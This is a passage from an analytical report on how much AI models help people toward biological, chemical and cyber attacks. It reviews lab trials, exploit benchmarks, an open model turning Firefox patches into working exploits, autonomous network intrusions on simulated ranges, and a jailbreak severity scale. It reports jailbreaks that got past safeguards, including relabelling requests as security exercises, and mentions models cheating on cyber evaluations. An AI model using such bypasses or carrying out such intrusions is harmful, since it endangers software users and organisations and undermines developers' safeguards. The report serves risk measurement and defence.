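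That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. The success rate would be 21% if all 56 were counted as having a workable approach. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have finished the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who picked the right approach may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that better advice on a computer-based step could have made a real difference to the physical result.

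The two studies also had different participants. The people who did so well on DNA-fragment design had technical backgrounds and could program, so they may have found it easier to check a sequence than the Cambridge participants did. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differed.

One other public trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested beginners in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert supplied DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce a peptide. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. The results suggested that AI helped, but the pilot had only ten participants and could not establish a benefit.

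Mid-2025 models seem to have helped novices start and continue a procedure, but it is uncertain whether they helped novices recover from failures or finish the work.

### Company trials and trained scientists

Companies have mostly tested whether models help people write plans. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 enrolled 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that people who know more biology can get more help from a model.

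Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. Anthropic reported that access to Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the scores of doctorate-level biologists on a written virus-reconstruction task, compared with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with Claude Mythos Preview, trained biologists who used models earned 64% of the available marks on a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, while those with only the internet earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

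The two trials used different tasks, so the lower ratio in the second, about 1.7, does not mean that the newer model was less helpful. Both results concern the second level of help, a coherent plan. They are good evidence that models can improve experts' plans, but nobody had to show that a plan worked.

There is much less laboratory evidence for trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The researchers completed the physical work, but their success does not measure uplift without a comparison to similar people working without the system. There appears to be no public randomised trial of AI help for experienced biologists doing laboratory work. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

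### The thin evidence on chemistry

Demonstrations in chemistry show what AI systems can make, but there is very little evidence on how much they help people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two systems built on GPT-4. ChemCrow combined the model with specialist software and a robotic chemistry platform to plan and carry out syntheses. Coscientist designed, ran and improved chemical reactions on automated equipment. Both produced real results, which are better evidence of functional ability than answers on a written test.

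The two demonstrations are still weak evidence about misuse. Trained researchers built the systems and supplied the equipment, and neither demonstration compared people with and without AI. The reactions were also legitimate chemistry, so neither tested how hard it is to obtain controlled materials or handle dangerous products safely.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes researchers who changed a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. Within hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical agents. This shows an alarming ability to design toxic molecules, but someone who wanted to use one would still have to make or obtain it. They could also use a known agent, so novel molecules may add little to the danger.

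Trials with people are rare. In Meta's 2024 trial of Llama 3, small teams planned either a biological or a chemical attack. The trial found no significant uplift, but it tested only planning, and the model is now very old. Anthropic's red team provides more recent evidence, but its three chemists disagreed widely about how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped. Active Site says its method could next test practical skills such as chemical synthesis.

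The biology trials cannot fill this gap, because a pathogen can multiply once produced, while the harm from a chemical weapon depends heavily on the amount made. Small-scale success is therefore a poorer guide to what an attacker could achieve in chemistry than in biology. A useful chemistry trial would have to measure whether AI helps with production as well as with the first synthesis, which researchers could study safely using a harmless product.

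### Does expert uplift matter more than novice uplift?

Some critics of the Cambridge trial argue that it studied the wrong people. A trained biologist may need help with only one difficult step, while a novice needs it at nearly every level. Experts are also better at judging a model's answers and more likely to have access to a laboratory. If the critics are right, models will make some experts dangerous before they make novices dangerous, and a null result for novices could reassure people when the risk has already risen.

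The company trials partly support this. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, and Anthropic found significant gains for trained biologists on written plans. The Cambridge trial adds little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience affected how much models helped with growing cells, but 84% of participants were in the bottom third of the study's experience scale.

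Specialists may have less to gain from a model because many could already do the work. If thousands of people have long had the ability and almost none have attacked, the main limit on expert attacks is probably intent, which a model's technical advice does not change. But expertise is narrow, so this argument applies less to experts in neighbouring fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A skilled microbiologist who has never worked with viruses may therefore gain more than a virologist.

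Another reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that a model raises the chance of success from 30% to 50% for 10,000 experts, and from 1% to 2% for a million novices with only basic training. If the same share of each group attempts an attack, the model adds five times as many successes among novices, even though each novice gains much less. In this example, novice uplift matters more overall, but expert uplift could still occur first.

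The calculation changes if experts' attacks would do more harm, since a specialist might be able to make something worse than a known pathogen. Insiders are a separate concern because they may already have access to dangerous materials and can get around security checks.

People whose expertise falls between that of novices and virologists may be the most important group to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. Such users also far outnumber virologists. A laboratory trial that included novices, biology graduates and experienced researchers, each with and without a current model, could show which group gains first and by how much.

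## What counts as usable help in cyberattacks?

The Cambridge trial took eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, but in cybersecurity, testers can often check whether an attack works by running it on a spare computer. Functional tests therefore require much less time and equipment than in biology, and they can come much closer to measuring actual harm.

Help with a cyberattack still comes in levels, and a model can succeed at one and fail at the next.

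| Level of help | What the attacker gains | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a flaw | An explanation of what is wrong | A person or another model marks the answer |
| Finding a flaw | A weakness that nobody had pointed out | Ask for an input that triggers it |
| Triggering a crash | A proof of concept | Run it on the flawed program and on the repaired one |
| Building a working exploit | Control of a program, or data it should protect | Check whether the attack reached a hidden secret |
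| Beating standard defences | An exploit that works reliably on software as people normally run it | Switch the defences on and repeat the attack |
| Completing an intrusion | Control of a network | Run the whole attack on a simulated network |

### Why a computer can do the marking

Software can check whether a cyberattack succeeded, because a successful attack changes what happens on a computer. Testers often hide a random string, called a flag, where an attacker should not be able to reach it. If an AI agent submits the flag, it has almost certainly got past the defenses, even if its reasoning looked odd.

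Testers can also attack the real target instead of a harmless stand-in. A security researcher can legally attack a copy of a web browser on their own machine, then reset it and try again.

Descriptions of flaws are harder to mark than flags, because judging an explanation takes expertise. But a flag shows only that an agent reached the secret, not how it did so or whether a security team would have noticed the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to examine the record of a run as well as its result.

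### From a crash to a working exploit

*CyberGym* (2025) tests the third level in the table, triggering a crash. In each of its 1,507 tasks, which come from 188 software projects, an agent receives a description of a known flaw and the code from before the repair. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw, but does not have to build an exploit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the next level by asking agents to build working exploits for 898 real flaws. For each flaw, agents received the source code, a description and an input that triggered it. The set included 520 flaws in ordinary programs such as the encryption library OpenSSL, 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the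 paper, provided feedback and access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

An exploit counted only if it ran code with privileges the attacker should not have had, captured the flag, and used the flaw the researchers had supplied. A separate AI agent judged whether the exploit had used that flaw. When the researchers checked 58 runs themselves, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

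Each model had two hours and one attempt per flaw. The developers had turned off their content filters, and the researchers had disabled the standard defences. The researchers later turned the defences back on and had the agents retry the flaws they had exploited.

| Model | Working exploits, of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
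| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores separate the models far more clearly than the virology tests do. The separation is especially clear in the kernel results, where only the top two models managed more than one exploit. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain, because Mythos Preview had adjusted instructions and only the Claude-based judge assessed its runs. In the check, that judge made two errors, both times crediting an exploit that used the wrong flaw.

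The success count also leaves out attacks that succeeded through a flaw other than the intended one. These account for 69 of the 226 flags Mythos Preview captured and 90 of the 210 that GPT-5.5 captured. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded them to compare models on the same problems, but an attacker who gains control of a program benefits just as much whichever flaw they used.

Some of the low scores may reflect a lack of persistence. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records show that it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It may sometimes have been right. The benchmark does not have a known exploit for every flaw, and some may not be exploitable, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

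When the time limit rose to six hours, Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was still finding new exploits well past two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Across all the models and both time limits, the agents exploited 239 of the flaws.

The cost of an exploit depends on whether failed attempts are counted. GPT-5.5's runs cost an average of $23 on the flaws it exploited, but an attacker can't know in advance which flaws those will be. Across all 898 flaws, the average was about $35 and the total was $31,000, or around $260 for each of its 120 exploits. By the same calculation, each exploit from Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300, even though its attempts cost less on average.

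Newer models do considerably better on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits amount to 13.4%, while OpenAI reports 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are strictly comparable only if OpenAI kept the same time limit and other conditions.

SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. That score alone would overstate the model's ability, because OpenAI reports a score of 39.0% on a version made from flaws dating from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or contamination may have raised the first score.

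### Exploits that survive standard defences

Ordinary computers run defences that were off in the main ExploitGym tests. Some randomise where a program keeps its code and data in memory, so an attacker cannot predict the location. Others confine a program to a sandbox, so a break-in does not spread to the rest of the machine.

With these switched on, 29% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 18% of GPT-5.5's still worked. The defences may not account for the whole drop, because each model had only one more attempt and some exploits might have failed on a second try anyway. Even so, the defences greatly raise the cost of each working exploit. Dividing GPT-5.5's original $31,000 among the 21 exploits that still worked gives nearly $1,500 each, before adding the cost of the second attempts.

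One of GPT-5.4's exploits shows how far apart the levels can be. It started with five lines of code that crashed a special debugging version of V8 but did no damage to the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 turned this code into an exploit that gave it control of the ordinary version. When the researchers switched the defences on, GPT-5.4 could no longer take control.

A usable exploit also has to work consistently. AISI measures reliability with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do a task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Later models exceeded the faster trend.

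Leading models still cannot break some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top "Elite" class. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not reliably show how difficult a challenge is for a model.

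### A Firefox exploit for $1,000

Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. During this period, known as the patch gap, anyone who can work out which flaw the fix repairs can attack people still running the old version. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, describes such fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

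*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of whether an AI model could exploit this gap by itself. The three work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 had a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version of Firefox was released. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then gave it no more help.

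GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. When a visitor opened a web page, the attacker could read a file on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

This is much stronger evidence of usable help than a benchmark score, because the target was real, current software with its normal protections on. It also shows how fast open models have advanced. Only a few months earlier, Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, which built four exploits with the defences off and none with them on, though it had just two hours per flaw.

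The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker could skip some of this work, such as the precautions that kept later information away from the model, but would probably still have some development costs. The average cost per exploit would then fall with each new one.

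The six successes are also not independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions needed the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Mozilla fixed it in the next release, which should make similar attacks harder. Attacks on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

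### When nobody has published an exploit

Security teams have long found it somewhat reassuring when a flaw has no public exploit, and the Exploit Maturity metric in CVSS 4.0 can lower the flaw's score in that case. They reasoned that few people could write an exploit themselves, so most attackers had to wait for someone else to publish one.

That reasoning is weaker if a model can write the exploit. If specialists have time to write private exploits for 20 out of 1,000 flaws that have no public exploit, each flaw has a 2% chance of having a private one. If models let attackers build exploits for 200 of them, the chance rises to 20%, even though a search for public code would still find nothing. Since a flaw with a public exploit has a 100% chance of being exploitable with existing code, the lack of a public exploit now reduces that chance by a factor of 5 instead of 50.

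Whether an exploit is public still has some value as a signal. Building an exploit takes money and someone has to decide to do it, while a public exploit is available to everyone at once. The Chrome result also shows that a freely available model still can't exploit some targets. But a defender can no longer assume that a flaw is hard to exploit just because nobody has published an exploit.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports similar results. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, even though Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. Keeping code private therefore does not fully protect a company from exploits built from its patches. Anthropic was testing its own restricted model, so the Epoch AI study is better evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do.

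Speed matters as much as cost. Ament and colleagues point out that Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which could still leave several days to use an exploit that took 12 to 48 hours to build. The shortest deadline in CISA's new directive, three days, is also longer than that build time. Defenders are safest assuming that an exploit will exist within a day or two of a fix becoming public. During the patch gap, however, users have no update to install, so only the software's developer can shorten the delay.

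### Breaking into a whole network

An exploit may give an attacker control of only one program or machine. To complete an intrusion, the attacker usually has to move through a network, gain further access and recover when something fails. AISI tests whether models can do this by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, represents a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route through it. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed an industrial control range in 3 of 10.

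AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the range, and security experts reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

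| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

These figures come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time. But it is highly reliable on this network. AISI has not yet shown how well the result carries over to other networks.

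A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models began with extra access to internal systems, though without login credentials. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

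Zero Energy had automated security controls, but it also had no team watching for intruders or responding to them. A security team might have cut off the attack in its first hour or missed it altogether, and we can't tell which from this test.

Other differences from a real network could have raised or lowered the result. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The models also lacked the internet access an attacker would have. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a description of the models' abilities, but their success against a defended company could be lower because defenders could make it less likely.

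AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not require the model to avoid detection, so a Critical rating can be correct even if nobody knows whether the model could evade a competent security team.

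### What a model adds to a person

All these tests measure the model alone. In biology the user has to do the physical work, but an AI agent can do much of a cyberattack itself, since it can run commands and respond to the results. Testing the model alone therefore comes much closer to measuring uplift in cybersecurity than it does in biology.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, compared attacks by autonomous AI agents with attacks in which a person guided the AI. Its *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) concludes that both approaches reduced but did not eliminate the expertise needed to attack live targets. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while the human-guided attacks could be quieter.

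This suggests that a skilled person can add something the model lacks. An expert can stop an agent from repeating a failed attempt hundreds of times, which would attract attention, while a beginner may not realise that the repetition is a problem. The same model could therefore help both of them produce a working attack, but help only the expert produce one that goes unnoticed.

OWASP's comparison does not measure uplift, because both approaches used AI. Evidence with a proper baseline is scarce in cybersecurity, which accounted for only one entry in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones roughly indicates how long an expert would need without a model, but it does not come from a comparison.

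A trial on a cyber range could use the design Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, with both beginners and professionals taking part. Software could record successes, time taken and the number of alerts. The trial would be most informative if it also had a security team defending against the participants.

An experienced exploit developer would probably use a model mainly to save time and money, while a beginner who could not otherwise have attacked Firefox might gain a new ability, provided they could set up the agent. Uplift also depends on the baseline. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A new closed model may therefore add a great deal to what people could do in 2025 but much less to what they can do with GLM-5.3.

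### Which attackers could use these results?

For a beginner, the most important measures are the skill required and access to the model. The best scores come from models without safeguards, and most people cannot get those models. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. GLM-5.3 is weaker than the Astra models but much easier to misuse. Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing their work as a security exercise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Epoch AI study independently supports their conclusion. The Firefox result is therefore more relevant to a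 beginner today than Zero Energy, although Zero Energy was the more impressive demonstration.

Criminals who can choose among many targets care most about the cost of each success, so they can accept a low success rate if failures are cheap. An attack that works on one network in ten has an 88% chance of working on at least one of 20 similar networks, if the attempts are independent. At $200 an attempt, all 20 would cost $4,000, far less than a single successful extortion might bring in. Avoiding detection also matters less to these attackers, as long as some victims aren't monitoring their networks. A model with a low benchmark score may therefore still be useful to them, particularly if the score counts only one attempt.

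Time matters most to attackers who depend on a flaw that will soon be fixed. If a model takes two weeks to build an exploit, the exploit may be worthless against a browser that updates every week, even if it costs very little to build. It could still work against a hospital that takes months to install updates. For skilled attackers, who could have built the exploit anyway, finishing in two days instead of two weeks may be the main uplift. The time saved could also let them attack targets that were not previously worth the effort.

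Spies who want information from one particular organisation need reliability and stealth. They cannot move on to an easier victim, and a failed attempt may alert the target and ruin the next one. If a model could always break into a network but a security team would catch it 70% of the time, its useful success rate would be 30%. Neither ExploitGym nor Zero Energy measures how often a model would be caught. Irregular's tests include 22 short challenges that cover evasion among other subjects, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. But hiding during a short challenge is much easier than staying hidden for months while people look for you, so the most important measurement for this kind of attacker is still missing.

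## How do jailbreak severity scales treat usable uplift?

Most attackers would need a jailbreak to reach the full abilities of a safeguarded model. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't already do. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026, and Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks soon afterwards.

### The Fable 5 episode

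Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, in June. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals from Resilient Cyber, reports that the Amazon researchers had allegedly got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

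The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence.

The government had good reason to worry. An earlier Mythos model had already built working exploits for real software. CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and for longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak or withdraw the model. If the jailbreak had unlocked most of what Mythos could do, attackers could have used it while the government waited for a full assessment.

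Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same outputs, and several less capable ones could, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique that works on an easy request may also work on one that only Fable 5 can handle. Settling this would require tests on harder tasks, preferably run by someone other than the developer.

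There was also some doubt about whether the prompts asked for anything harmful. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs.

The government lifted the controls, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was coming back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and outputs. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified this result.

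### Four scores and a level

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in a June 2026 paper that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes them for grading the reports they receive by their own opaque rules.

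Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
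| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

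The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational", however public or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets the initial level at CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is unreliable. Other reasons include the developer having no quick way to block the jailbreak, or attackers being able to combine it with another one.

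Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields a textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because anyone can find the same thing in a tutorial.

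Capability gain is a reasonable measure of usable uplift. It compares the jailbroken model with the scanners, public exploit tools and other models an attacker could already use. It also accounts for output quality. Under the draft, a jailbroken model that lists 50 flaws, only two of them real, gets a lower score because an attacker who can't tell which two are real still needs an expert.

The scale also separates two kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes a gifted prompter days to get working, but then produces an attack that no human expert in the group could have written, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

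A weakness of capability gain is that it favours help for experts. Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that turns beginners into moderately capable attackers scores lower than one that speeds up professionals. This makes sense for attacks on well-defended targets, but it gives little weight to the harm that many beginners could do together. Breadth does not correct for this, because it counts the tasks a jailbreak works on rather than the people it helps.

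### Log4Shell, then and now

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a great many programs include. It became public in December 2021 and got the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, as Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reported.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have produced a large capability gain by giving an attacker a secret way into a vast number of systems. Today, the same jailbreak would produce no gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. It would be rated CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

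Log4Shell was still dangerous more than two years after its disclosure. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, a guide to choosing which flaws to fix, gives it an EPSS score of about 0.976 in February 2024, which means attackers were almost certain to keep trying it. A company still running the old version of Log4j would have been in serious danger, but a model that told an attacker about the flaw would hardly have added to that danger.

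The zero applies only to finding the flaw. A jailbroken model that could also, on its own, locate vulnerable machines, break into them and move through their networks might save an attacker weeks. An assessor would have to compare that whole operation with what existing tools can do, and the age of the flaw would not be enough to judge the uplift.

The example also shows why Anthropic's test of weaker models mattered so much in June. If those models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The rule is sound, but it suits the company that wrote it, since Anthropic had just suspended public access to its own product over a jailbreak that its tests suggested gave attackers no added capability. The ban on lowering a level limits a developer's ability to play down its own problems, but a developer that wants a low rating can still judge the capability gain to be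 zero.

Whoever makes that judgement needs to decide which tools count as the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this an open question, and it has since become more important. GLM-5.3, the open model that built the Firefox exploits, came out two months after the Fable 5 episode. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that let Fable 5 build a browser exploit might have scored high for capability gain in June and much lower by October, because by then attackers could get similar help from GLM-5.3.

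### Where is the harm?

The scale has no axis for how much damage a successful attack would do, despite having "severity" in its name. Suppose one jailbreak helps experts break into the controllers that run water plants, and another helps them break into video game servers. If the two are equally narrow, easy to use and hard to find, they will get the same scores on three of the four axes.

Harm can still affect the result, because the top score for capability gain requires severe consequences and the assessor can raise the final level. In either case, a reader couldn't tell how much of the rating came from the harm. CVSS also adds harm to ease of attack, but it scores harm in separate metrics that anyone can look up.

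Anthropic does sort cyber tasks partly by harm when it decides what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It prohibits ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, are "high-risk dual use", and Fable 5 blocks them too. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", and fixing known flaws is benign. The severity scale has no axis for these categories. Reporting the category next to the CJS level would be an easy way to distinguish an attack on a water plant from one on a game server.

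*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates individual requests separately on their contribution to an attack, offensive risk, technical complexity, benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users would ask the same thing. The framework helps an organisation decide which requests a model should refuse and does not measure how bad a jailbreak is, but it shows that evaluators can score contribution to an attack separately from risk.

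Adding the axes together causes a different problem, because a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 elsewhere would have the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might be a secret technique that gives experts a powerful attack on a single target, and the second a mildly useful trick that is fairly easy to find. A software company deciding what to fix today might reasonably treat them alike, but an intelligence agency worried about a foreign state would not, because a state needs only one copy of a technique and can hire people who know how to use it.

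Adding the scores has a mathematical defence. Expected harm is a product of several quantities, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. If each point on every axis represented a threefold increase in expected harm, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on two axes would be nine times as dangerous, and the sum would rank jailbreaks correctly. The stop at zero is also consistent with multiplication, since a jailbreak that provides no gain adds no harm, whatever the other quantities are.

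However, Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no evidence that a point for discoverability is worth as much as a point for capability gain. Stopping at zero capability gain also makes scores jump. For a jailbreak that is public, broad and effortless, raising the gain from 0 to 1 would add the full scores from the other three axes. Two careful assessors who disagreed slightly about the gain could therefore rate the same jailbreak several levels apart.

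A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but someone else could still find it independently. CNAS notes that new methods have made jailbreaks easier to discover. In April 2026, the UK institute took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. A low score may therefore be out of date within weeks, and nobody outside the attackers' group would know.

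### The case for a single number

Governments and companies had no common way to describe the Fable 5 jailbreak. One side stressed the credibility of the person who reported it and the other stressed how narrow it was, and both could have been right. With a shared scale, they would at least have argued about the same four things. A single severity level also lets governments and companies agree on responses in advance, such as how quickly a developer must fix a CJS-3 jailbreak and whom it must tell.

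A single number also helps with sorting reports. Anthropic has opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and the people who read the reports need to decide which to look at first. That is hard to do with four separate scores, because one jailbreak will often be more severe than another on some axes and less severe on others.

These are good reasons to have a level, but a report could still include the four scores. Readers could use the level for sorting and the scores for decisions. The report could also give the date and the tools in the baseline. Without the date, a CJS-0 for finding Log4Shell would look like a mistake to anyone who remembered the vulnerability from 2021.

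Resilient Cyber supports a common scale but fears that organisations will misuse it as they misused CVSS, by treating the score as the whole risk. The same jailbreak matters much more on a model with access to a company's production systems than on a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's scale rates what a technique offers an attacker but doesn't account for what the model can access in a particular company. Users would have to add that information themselves, and Resilient Cyber points out that most organisations never did so with CVSS.

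### Other ways to score a jailbreak

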